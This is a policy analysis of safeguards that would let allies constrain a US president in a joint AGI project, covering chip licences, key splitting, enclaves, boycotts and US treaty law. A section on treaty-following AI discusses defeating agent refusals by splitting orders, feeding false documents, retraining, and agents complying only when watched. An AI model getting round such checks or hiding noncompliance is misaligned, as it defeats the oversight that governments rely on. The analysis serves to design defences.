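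Petrie calculates that ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Licences might last for several days so that a network failure would not stop the machines. If the allies stopped signing licences, a seized data centre would stop working within days as its existing ones expired, even if the president had disconnected it from all outside networks.

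Licences could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes keys that unlock a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Slowing chips would be useful in smaller disputes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a complete shutdown too drastic for many threats, partly because it would interrupt other work on the same machines.

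If each founder could stop the project alone, each could also use that power for extortion. In the invented example, the eight allies' shares are worth about 2 on average. One ally could threaten to stop a project worth 100 unless it received money or a change of policy. The threat might not be believable, since the ally would lose its own share, but a government under pressure from China might carry it out anyway.

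Extortion would also make leaving more attractive. If the United States expected to give up 10 in concessions, staying would be worth 42 instead of 52. If it could still get nine tenths of the value after leaving, the cost needed to deter exit would rise from 38 to 48.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to limit this problem in a broader system, in which chips enforce rules that several governments have agreed. Every government with a veto would have to sign any change to the rules. The existing rules would expire after, for example, three months unless a majority extended them. One government could block a change but could not shut everything down. A joint AGI project could similarly require six of the nine founders to sign licences, so that any four founders could stop the machines but no ally could do so alone.

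Licences restrict only the chips that need them, so a president could get around them by running the model on ordinary chips if the United States had a readable copy of the weights. Aarne and Petrie expect that a government that can make its own chips could gradually leave their system by producing unrestricted ones, although this would give other governments time to react. They also warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

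A government that physically holds the chips is also the hardest opponent to guard against. Petrie designed his system mainly to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking chips, and treats stopping a government from doing so openly as a more ambitious goal. Ansari thinks even a government could not practically alter thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is that it could tamper with their design or manufacture and weaken a whole production run. The allies would have reason to worry about this because American companies design many of the leading AI chips.

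Aarne and Petrie propose inspecting one in every thousand finished devices in detail, which would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000. Governments that distrusted one another could also each supply a security processor for the same chip, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed.

### Splitting the key to the weights

In addition to using kill switches to control the chips, the founders could encrypt the weights so that they are unreadable without a secret key. Threshold key sharing splits that key so that a set number of holders must combine their parts to use it. MacAskill would distribute parts of the encrypted weights among the founders, if technically feasible. It would be simpler to encrypt the weights once and split only the key, which is a much smaller file.

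In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. Suppose four founders want any three of them to be able to recover a key, which is the number 7.

1. They choose two random numbers, such as 2 and 3, and use them with the key to write a polynomial: *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The key is the value of the polynomial at *x* = 0.
2. Each founder receives one other value as a share: *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 23, *f*(3) = 40 and *f*(4) = 63. Everyone then destroys the original polynomial.
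3. Any three shares are enough, because only one polynomial of this type passes through three given points. The first three founders can calculate *f*(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7.
4. Two shares are not enough, because many polynomials of this type pass through two points, and they give different keys.

With such small whole numbers, the first two founders could still work out that the key is odd. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

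A six-of-nine system works the same way, with a polynomial that goes up to *x*⁵ and nine shares. *PraxiMLP* (2025) describes another method, a two-of-three system that writes the secret as the sum of three random numbers and gives each party a different pair of them. Extending that method to six of nine would require 126 numbers, and each founder would hold 56 of them, compared with only one under the polynomial method.

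Washington might reject MacAskill's rule because it would let six allies unlock the weights without the United States. The founders could prevent this by splitting the key into two random numbers that add up to it. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses this kind of split, in which one number alone reveals nothing about the secret. The United States would hold one number, and the eight allies would share the other so that any five of them could recover it. Unlocking the weights would then require both the United States and at least five allies.

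The founders would also have to create the key together. If an American contractor generated it and then handed out the shares, the contractor could secretly keep a copy.

A split key would protect stored weights well. A president who seized a backup, or a new model still waiting for approval, would have only an unreadable file. But a chip needs the weights in usable form to run the model, and someone physically holds that chip. An AGI in constant use would be unlocked almost all the time. If the president's engineers copied the weights while the model was running, the allies could not undo this by later withholding their shares of the key.

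### Using the weights without revealing them

Engineers have several ways to let people use a model without giving them the weights. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied confidential questions about biology. Neither could see the other's material, and each could approve or deny every computation in the test. Once the enclave was set up, the test took less than two hours.

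The trial showed that a government and a company can jointly control how a model is used when both want the arrangement to work. Keeping control of a model against the host government's wishes is much harder. According to Ansari, makers of secure enclaves generally do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari also cites a 2025 report that found the protected mode on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

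*AI Security Priorities* proposes research on a special device to hold the weights, with as few outside connections as possible. Existing enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simpler device would be easier to defend.

Another approach, which could suit a project in which no country should have its own copy of the model, is to split the model among the participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which each participant trains and runs only part of a model. The system keeps changing the parts without changing how the whole model works, so parts collected at different times do not fit together. But the design assumes that the project needs far more computing power than any participant can provide. The United States would host half of this project's computing power and has most of the world's, so the assumption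 would be false from the start.

Cryptographers can also split both the weights and the data into shares and compute on the shares directly. *SecureRouter* and *PraxiMLP* do this, but they assume that participants follow the procedure even if they try to learn one another's secrets. A president breaking the agreement would not follow the procedure.

Even if the weights stayed locked, the United States could train another model. Most of the engineers might be American, and they would remember how they built the first one. Ansari notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. A lock on the weights would therefore delay a president who left the project, and its value would depend on what the allies could do in that time.

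### Joint ownership

Because the project would own the AGI, a 52 percent share would not entitle the United States to run it alone. Ownership would be most useful to the allies in their own territory, where their courts could block sales of services that used the model without permission and perhaps seize the assets of companies that supplied those services. A contractor with many customers in Europe and Japan might therefore refuse to help a president who had taken the model. That would make leaving harder and might slow US work on the model.

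To enforce their rights inside the United States, the allies would have to persuade American courts to rule against the government, and Congress could change the law. Legal ownership also does not physically prevent anyone from running a model. The treaty should at least make a member forfeit its shares if it leaves in breach of the agreement. Otherwise the United States could take a copy of the AGI and still claim 52 percent of whatever the allies earned from theirs. The members could also deposit money or other assets in one another's countries, which they would forfeit if they broke the agreement.

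### Chips and lithography machines

Some allies already control things the United States needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that countries in the supply chain could refuse to supply the United States with chips or chipmaking equipment, or threaten to supply China instead. They could also close their markets to American AI products or bar their citizens from working on American projects.

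He presents these threats mainly as a way to bring the United States into the project, but the allies could also use them against a president who withdrew from it. Carrying them out would not require new technology, since governments already restrict exports of chips and lithography machines to China. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

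A supply cut would do little at first, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the cut lost the United States 15 a year in the earlier invented example, where it keeps nine tenths of the value, it would lose 30 over two years and 45 over three. Deterring exit takes a loss of 38, so the threat would work only if the president expected the allies to maintain the cut for more than two and a half years, and cared about losses that might come after leaving office.

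A boycott would hurt the allies too. Their companies would lose American customers, and several of their governments depend on American military protection. TSMC, which dominates advanced chip production, is in Taiwan, outside the founding group, so the founders could not be sure it would join. The United States also has its own advanced chipmaker, Intel.

Threatening a boycott too early could weaken it. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls lead the target to develop its own technology faster. Repeated threats might similarly persuade Washington to pay for American replacements. The allies would probably do better to keep the United States dependent on their equipment and cut off supply only if it clearly tries to take over the project.

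### What engineers could have ready in time

Ansari assesses how close 20 hardware measures are to practical use. The table shows the ratings for some that a joint AGI project might need.

| Measure | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and lithography machines | Usable now |
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now |
| Software that verifies where a chip is | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
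| Secure enclaves that can verify how developers train advanced AI | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that start only when several governments sign | Speculative, with no prototype |

The measures that would most directly limit a president who wants to leave the agreement are the least developed. The basic mathematics of splitting a key is well established, but governments have not worked out how to use it to control a training run. They would have to decide who holds each part of the key, what happens if a signatory does not respond, and how to keep the approval process from slowing the work.

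Chips that measure and limit their own use would also take time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. If work started in early 2027, they would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. A joint project could move faster because it would need the chips only in its own data centres, but it would still have to wait for them to be developed.

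*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a separate processor that checks how people use them, but acknowledges that the first versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* noted in July 2026 that measures to enforce rules on chips were still mostly policy proposals.

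Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be unbreakable, provided that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, as with international monitoring of nuclear material. This is a sensible standard for catching a government that cheats in secret. It offers much less protection against a president who announces that the United States is leaving, because the allies would already know. They would need hardware that resisted attack long enough for them to respond.

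### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and co-authors, proposes a different kind of protection, in which AI agents are designed to carry out a government's instructions loyally unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a president told such an AGI to copy its weights to a military site without the required votes, it should refuse.

Treaty-following AI could replace some of the restraint that people now provide. Officials may refuse an illegal order because they think it is wrong, or because they fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. They may also tell journalists about it. Maas and co-authors point out that AI agents designed only to be loyal would have much less reason to refuse or to tell journalists.

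In the simplest version of treaty-following AI, an agent would reason in writing before accepting a goal or taking an action. It would look for parts of the treaty that might apply, consider what they mean and estimate the chance of a breach. The agent would refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

A president might try to keep AI agents from refusing an order by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks. One agent could prepare storage at a military site, another could test the connection and a third could transfer a file without checking its contents. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent in a team might find its own task lawful even when the combined result was unlawful. To recognise the overall plan, the agents would need enough information about one another's work.

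The AI agent would make the first judgment about what the treaty means. It could apply the Vienna Convention's rules, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. The governments could also write more specific rules and set up a tribunal whose decisions the agents would follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases so that agents had guidance before a crisis.

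A tribunal would be particularly important in a joint AGI project. An agent loyal to Washington might interpret the treaty in favour of the United States, or accept an unlikely version of the facts, such as a president's claim that the allies had broken the treaty first. The treaty should therefore instruct agents to treat such a claim as unproven until the tribunal has ruled.

Someone could also try to mislead the agents with false documents. Maas and co-authors cite tests in which leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian propaganda network at least 33 percent of the time. A government could publish false evidence of how members had applied the AGI treaty in the past. Agents could avoid some of this false evidence by using only records that all members had authenticated.

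Treaty-following AI could make a president respect a treaty's notice period for withdrawal, but it would not by itself prevent exit. The proposal leaves open when and how such a treaty should allow members to leave. If the agreement on AGI required two years' notice, the agents should keep refusing prohibited orders for those two years. Once the withdrawal took effect, the treaty would no longer bind the United States, and an agent designed only to follow that treaty would no longer refuse those orders.

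A treaty-following AI might not enforce a ban by Congress on unauthorised exit either, because the ban would be a US statute, not part of the treaty. Maas and co-authors build on an earlier proposal for "law-following AI", which would obey domestic law. An agent that followed both the treaty and US law would have a reason to reject an unauthorised exit. But it would then have to decide whether the statute was constitutional. OLC would say it was not, and no court has settled the question.

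The founders could instead design the AGI to keep following some of the rules after a member left. For example, it might always refuse to attack a former partner or to help one person seize power. Applying every rule permanently would be harder to defend, because the AGI would disobey an elected government that had left the agreement lawfully.

Anyone with usable weights, enough chips and the right expertise could try to train the agent to stop following the treaty. The agent might refuse to help, but human engineers or another AI could do the work. Ansari reports that adjusting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it originally. For a president who had obtained the weights, retraining might therefore be one of the cheapest parts of leaving the treaty.

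Maas and co-authors suggest checking that a government's agents still have the approved weights, and comparing samples of their legal decisions with those of an independent agent. These checks could expose secret retraining as long as inspectors had access, but a president who had seized the data centre could shut the inspectors out. It is also hard to tell whether an agent follows a treaty or only appears to when watched. When they wrote the proposal, Maas and co-authors considered existing agents too unreliable for it to be put into practice.

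Treaty-following AI would work best alongside a split key, because the president would then need allied votes to unlock the weights for retraining. But if the model was already running on American chips, the allies would have to rely on the security of those chips.

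## The case against relying on allies

All these safeguards depend on the United States agreeing to them, and on the agreement still mattering once AGI exists. Critics doubt that either condition will hold. Some also think an allied veto would do harm even if it worked, and the Constitution may not allow some of the safeguards.

### Whether the United States would sign

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill lists several reasons why the US might join. Members would share the costs, and the project would have first claim on the most advanced chips. Member governments could promise to buy chips years ahead, which would encourage TSMC to expand. Leading American researchers who were reluctant to work on a government project might be more willing to join an international one and put up with stricter security.

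MacAskill's list of threats is more dramatic. Allies could build a rival system, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. They could offer model weights to China, or even attack American data centres. He admits that much of this looks unlikely today, but he expects governments to act differently if they think AGI is close and that they might lose all their power to whoever builds it.

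He adds that the threats may not need to be very believable, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But milder terms also restrain a president less. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted copy of the plan, acknowledges that the United States might not accept allied kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy only those. If each country's share of the chips matched its share of the project, the eight allies together could destroy only 15 percent of the chips.

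US policy in 2026 gives little sign that Washington would accept even the milder terms. The June order that cut off Anthropic's leading models applied to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. It made no exception for allies. When the government began to ease the ban two weeks later, it started with American companies it trusted, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. MacAskill also suggests that allies could threaten to bar their citizens from working on American AI projects. That threat looks weak after the order, because Washington itself shut foreign employees out of the best models.

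*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, under an arrangement the White House called voluntary. At the end of September, Trump announced an accord with the leaders of six American technology companies and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it leaves the companies to police themselves. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS, 2026) lists the accord and a dialogue with China among the administration's recent initiatives. Neither the accord nor the dialogue gives an allied government a vote.

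Some analysts think the United States would be right to refuse such an agreement. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, call it foolish for the country to "tie its own hands" while it leads in AI, because rivals would use the time to catch up. They also expect governments to break such agreements whenever their security or prosperity is at stake. They mainly argue against global safety treaties, whereas a joint project would combine the chips and researchers of allied democracies and might increase their lead over China. But their prediction that governments will break agreements applies to the United States too.

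Supporters of a joint project can answer that they need only one willing president and Congress. MacAskill wants a detailed design ready in case opinion in Washington changes suddenly. A president who feared what a successor might do with AGI would have a reason to sign terms the successor would dislike. MacAskill thinks a joint project is most likely if American leaders come to expect an explosive improvement in AI, because they would then accept greater sacrifices and their allies would make more serious threats. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. The objection is therefore strong against any plan that needs American agreement soon, but much weaker against preparing for a later opportunity.

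### Promises made before AGI

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment is credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. Even if a president signs an agreement to share AGI and sincerely means to honor it, the United States could break it, because keeping it may no longer be worthwhile once AGI exists.

In the earlier invented example, where the project was worth 100, a penalty of 38 cancelled the American gain from leaving with nine tenths of the value. If AGI made the project worth 1,000, the American share of 52 percent would be worth 520 and leaving would be worth 900, so the penalty would have to be 380 to cancel the gain. A penalty fixed beforehand at 38 would be only a tenth of what the allies needed.

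Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. They cite a 2006 paper by Robert Powell as a standard account of how such a shift can turn bargaining into conflict, even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and can do. The side losing power expects the other to demand more later, and no promise made today can rule that out, so the declining side has a reason to act while it is still strong. America's allies are very unlikely to start a war over AGI, but they might refuse to give up their own AI projects.

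Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find most ordinary reassurances weak, and much of their analysis also applies to allies. A country that breaks a public promise damages its reputation, but with overwhelming power it might no longer need other countries' goodwill. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if they thought the country gained from it, though they would probably mind more if the promise was to an ally such as Canada.

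Heavy American spending on a joint project would be weak evidence that the US intended to honor its agreements. A government that planned to betray its partners would also spend money to keep them cooperating, and it would gain more from their trust than an honest government would.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. One president cannot guarantee the next one's intentions, and even a restrained leader might become more ambitious once domination was possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that when a state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives. The paper is about the United States and China, but a president who thought China was about to build AGI first might see an allied veto as a threat to US survival.

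Supporters of joint control reply that the allies should control part of the system before it becomes powerful, rather than depend on punishing the United States later. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, keeping American chips in escrow. The United States would place the chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. MacAskill's foreign data centres would have a similar effect.

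Chips also make a better deposit than money because they would probably become more valuable as AGI did, so the penalty for breaking the agreement would grow along with the temptation to break it. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so before the host country destroyed them.

Control of the chips and weights might still not be enough. The AGI could design a new weapon, which a president could then use without the AGI. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. The allies would therefore need votes on which research the AGI does and how the project trains later systems, as well as when to deploy a finished model.

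On the other hand, the allies might need protection for only a few years. Patell and Guest point out that other countries may expect to catch up eventually, and may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. Commitments that would fail against a permanent American monopoly could still be enough to protect allies during a temporary American lead.

There is also a good argument against settling everything in advance. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends interim terms with a fixed date for renegotiation, because institutions for a world with AGI are very hard to design, and people could design them better later with AGI's help. Interim terms worked for Intelsat, but the United States might be far stronger than its allies by the time they renegotiate the terms for AGI.

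If the interim terms expired when the talks failed, the United States could wait for the deadline and keep whatever was on its territory. The allies could refuse a worse deal if the interim terms instead stayed in force until six of the nine founders approved new ones. MacAskill's draft treaty has a deadline but does not specify which would happen. The founders could leave the profits and most of the rules open to renegotiation, while keeping the allied votes and the split key in place throughout.

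### Speed, secrecy and foreign interests

A veto that worked would still have drawbacks. MacAskill's list of disadvantages includes more bureaucracy, which could make a joint project fall behind its competitors or handle a dangerous AI system badly. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares rapid AI development to a military campaign, where commanders must use their own judgment because events move faster than written rules. If the project discovered that a new model was attacking other computers, it could not wait for six governments to approve a response.

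But allied votes would cover only a few decisions in MacAskill's plan, and most of those are decisions to start something. A slow decision to deploy a model is often safer than a quick one, and MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be extremely valuable. The project's managers could be allowed to stop a system at once and need allied votes only to restart it. This would not help if the project had to deploy a new system quickly to defend against an attack, so the founders might need to agree on some emergency uses in advance.

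Bostrom also worries about spies. An international project might have staff from many countries, some of them with diplomatic protection, and he thinks preventing theft could be very difficult even among allies. The danger depends on what the members share. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 5 percent chance of having any secret it holds stolen. If all nine know how to build the AGI, the chance that this knowledge is stolen from at least one of them is about 37 percent. If each instead holds one of the nine parts of a key, and any six parts are enough to use it, the chance that enough parts are stolen is about one in a million.

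These figures understate the risk to the key, because one capable spy agency might target all nine governments. They still suggest that the founders should share control of the weights widely and technical knowledge narrowly. But an ally cannot vote sensibly on a training run it knows nothing about. Each government would need at least a few experts with full access, and any of them could leak technical secrets.

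Allied governments would also have interests of their own. Dutch ministers answer to Dutch voters and might oppose a system that could design a replacement for ASML's machines. Another government might trade its vote for lower tariffs. American voters could not remove either government. The allies also might not always favour democracy. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

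A purely American project might not answer to voters either. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not know about it while he was vice president. Under MacAskill's plan, moreover, the allies could stop an American president from using the AGI in certain ways, but they could not use it themselves against American wishes.

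### Handing federal decisions to an international body

American law may also limit the powers Congress can give to an international body. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let others fill in the details if it gives them a clear enough principle to follow. Courts almost always uphold delegations to federal agencies, but an international body is a harder case because neither Congress nor the president controls it.

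The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, required wealthy countries to stop producing a pesticide called methyl bromide, but its members could approve exceptions for critical uses at later meetings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on the American exceptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it believed the rule allowed more of the pesticide than the members' decisions did.

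The court ruled for the agency. It treated the members' decisions as political commitments between governments, not as law that an American court could enforce. The judges thought that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because an international meeting could then change Americans' legal obligations without further action by Congress. They interpreted the treaty and the statute to avoid those problems, so they did not decide whether Congress could ever delegate such a power.

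Votes in a joint AGI project would be later decisions of the same kind. Under MacAskill's draft, for example, members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval, and the project could change that number over time. After *NRDC v. EPA*, a court would probably not enforce a new limit against an American company just because the project had voted for it. A federal agency could solve this legal problem by adopting each new limit as a regulation. But the president could tell the agency not to, and would therefore regain some of the control that the allies were supposed to have.

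A veto is easier to defend than a power to make new rules. Congress could prohibit anyone from deploying the AGI except for uses the founders approved. Congress would then have made the rule, and the allies' votes would only determine when it applied. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a somewhat similar law that made federal tobacco inspections compulsory in a market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. But those growers were Americans whom the law directly affected, and a court might treat foreign governments differently.

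Congress has also given foreigners a role in applying American law. Under NAFTA, panels of American and foreign experts could review certain import duties in place of American courts, and their rulings were binding. Opponents challenged this arrangement, but no court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. If the military used the AGI, a president could argue that no law or treaty may give foreign governments a veto over how American forces fight. Congress could reply that the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and decide which weapons to fund.

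Presidents have sometimes chosen to share military control. From 1958, Britain hosted American-made Thor nuclear missiles, which the two governments could launch only by joint decision, with a British officer and an American officer each holding a key. In 1996, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could not stop President Clinton from placing American troops under the operational control of a United Nations commander, because the president has the authority to choose commanders. The same reasoning would let a later president take that control back. Allies who wanted a lasting veto over military uses of AGI would be safer with a physical key, as the British had with Thor.

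### Foreign shareholders instead of allied votes

Bostrom would give other countries a stake in AGI without a new international organisation. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. In one version, a single American company builds AGI. Its ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special classes carry ten or a thousand, and no country can own more than perhaps 20 percent. The US government regulates the company and can block unsafe products, but promises not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

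This model would be much easier to set up than a joint project, because several leading AI developers already have shareholders around the world and private investors would pay most of the costs. Bostrom is not very confident in it and offers it mainly for comparison with other plans.

He suggests several ways to protect the company from being seized by the government. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Its American data centres could be set up to shut down unless enough countries kept sending signed messages. Rich and politically influential investors, including Americans, would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, though a president with an obedient AGI might care less about their support.

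Bostrom argues that the United States protects property better than it keeps treaties. A later statute can override a treaty, but the Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property. Foreign shareholders can sue to enforce those requirements.

Some historical evidence suggests that private owners can check a president better than allies can. The owners of the steel mills that Truman seized won their case in less than two months, while no court has forced a president back into a treaty. But Truman lost because Congress had not authorised the seizure, and Congress could authorise the seizure of an AGI company.

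The Fifth Amendment also protects the owners' money better than their control. One of Bostrom's own examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux Nation. The US military seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux should receive about $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land back. Allies who had invested in AGI to prevent one leader from controlling it would be in a similar position if the government took their shares and paid for them.

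A president might not need to take over the company. Bostrom lists some of the government's existing powers over defence companies, including security clearances, export controls, limits on foreign shareholders' votes, and a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. In June 2026 the government decided who could use Anthropic's best models, although it did not own the company and shareholders had no vote on the order.

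Forethought objects that corporate boards have not been designed or tested to govern political power. A chief executive with control of AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought also expects the government to intervene in any private project that gets close to AGI. The result would be a government project anyway, but one set up hastily and without allies.

Bostrom sees the division between company and government as a safeguard, because each could refuse to go along with the other. A nationalised American project would not have this division. But the safeguard works only if the company's leaders are willing to refuse, and a president might win them over with contracts or threaten them with prosecution.

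Foreign shareholders would therefore have a better chance in court than treaty partners, but less say over how a president used the AGI. Bostrom notes that the two approaches are compatible, since a treaty could later add to the company's protections. One way to combine them would be to give the allied governments a golden share, which lets its owner veto certain decisions. If a president overrode that veto, the allies could sue as property owners as well as complain about a broken treaty.

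## Would a US court stop a president who left anyway?

An ally or shareholder who sued over a US exit from a joint AGI project would have to persuade a judge to hear the case before arguing about who was right. So far, every lawsuit against a president's exit from a treaty has ended in dismissal. A judge may decide that politicians should settle the dispute or that the plaintiff has no right to sue. Even a judge who is willing to hear the case may rule too late to matter or be unable to order anything useful.

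The treaty exits of 2026 have not changed this record. In January, Trump directed the government to leave dozens of agreements and organisations, including the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* reported that an environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity, was considering a lawsuit. There is no sign that it or anyone else had sued over a treaty exit by early December. However, *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law* (Clark, 2026) reported that the Justice Department cited the climate exit in a suit to strike down a state law that charges energy producers for their emissions.

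### Political questions after *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*

In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs that a dispute is a political question. The two that matter most for treaties are that the Constitution gives the issue to another branch and that judges have no legal standard for deciding it. In *Goldwater*, the case about the Taiwan defence treaty, four justices relied mainly on the lack of a standard. In 2002, a federal judge also found a political question when he dismissed Representative Dennis Kucinich's challenge to George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*).

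The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier stage of the dispute over passports and Jerusalem that the president won in 2015. The lower courts had refused to decide the case, thinking it would draw them into the question of who governs Jerusalem. Eight of the nine justices disagreed. The family wanted judges to enforce a right that Congress had written into a statute, not to choose a policy on Jerusalem, so the judges had to decide what the statute meant and whether it was constitutional. The Court considered this ordinary judicial work, even though the Constitution has no express rule on recognising foreign governments and the judges would have to rely partly on history.

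A law against leaving an AGI agreement would put a court in a similar position. Curtis Bradley's predictions about two treaties show how much difference such a law could make. No statute forbids leaving the climate convention, and Bradley told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that a court would probably either call that exit a political question or rule for Trump. Section 1250A forbids leaving NATO, and he told Goldsmith, in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?*, that there was a real chance a court would rule on the merits if someone with a financial loss sued.

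Nevitt and Patel are more doubtful, and find it hard to imagine judges ruling on a treaty exit even if Congress had banned it. The four justices in *Goldwater* were wary partly because the Taiwan treaty was a promise to use military force, and the government could argue that an AGI project is equally military. But no majority adopted the four justices' view, whereas *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* is a binding precedent. If there is a clear statute, the political question doctrine is probably no longer the main obstacle.

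### Private plaintiffs

Standing is harder. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that has happened or soon will, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a court can remedy. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* were environmentalists who said that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered animals. Two of them had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return some day, but the Court held that this was not enough.

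An injury that everyone shares does not give anyone the right to sue. Koh told Schonhardt that this is a problem for lawsuits over the climate convention, because climate change harms everybody. A citizen who feared that AGI would give a leader unchecked power would face the same problem. The plaintiff would probably have to be someone who had lost something smaller but more personal, such as a job or a contract.

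On 24 July 2026, congressional staff, legal scholars, former government lawyers and litigators met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, to plan for a lawsuit over US withdrawal from NATO. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Most American dealings with NATO go through the executive branch, which is unlikely to sue itself, so the participants had to look hard for other possible plaintiffs.

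They considered Americans who work directly for NATO as possible plaintiffs, because those jobs require citizenship of a member country. There may be fewer than 100 of them, and NATO could remove their legal injury by letting them keep their jobs. Virginia might sue through Old Dominion University or the city of Norfolk, which both appear to have contracts with a NATO command based there. Defence companies with direct NATO contracts would have a clear financial loss but little desire to sue the administration. Small technology firms with awards from NATO's innovation programme might be more willing, since they would lose a larger share of their income.

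Other statutes might help a plaintiff. The Congressional Research Service notes that several laws simplify purchases and exports involving NATO countries or provide visas for NATO staff. Someone who lost a benefit under one of these laws could argue that the exit had taken away a legal right. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a plaintiff whose statutory right was violated must also have suffered real harm to sue.

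### Lawsuits by Congress

Individual members of Congress usually can't sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel particular items of spending. They had voted against it. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because the law affected every member equally and neither chamber had authorised them to sue.

Under *Raines*, legislators may still be able to sue if an official has made their votes worthless. This happened in *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), where twenty Kansas state senators had cast enough votes to defeat a constitutional amendment, but the lieutenant governor broke the tie in its favour. The Supreme Court let them sue. Some participants at Brookings thought 34 US senators might be able to sue on the same grounds. When all 100 senators attend, 34 can block a treaty. If leaving a treaty also requires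 a two-thirds vote of the Senate, a president who leaves alone has deprived those 34 of a vote they would have won.

The theory conflicts with Section 1250A, which also lets Congress approve an exit by an ordinary Act. The senators would have to argue that this part of the law is unconstitutional while relying on the rest. The theory also wouldn't help with a project founded by a congressional-executive agreement, because 34 senators could never have rejected that agreement.

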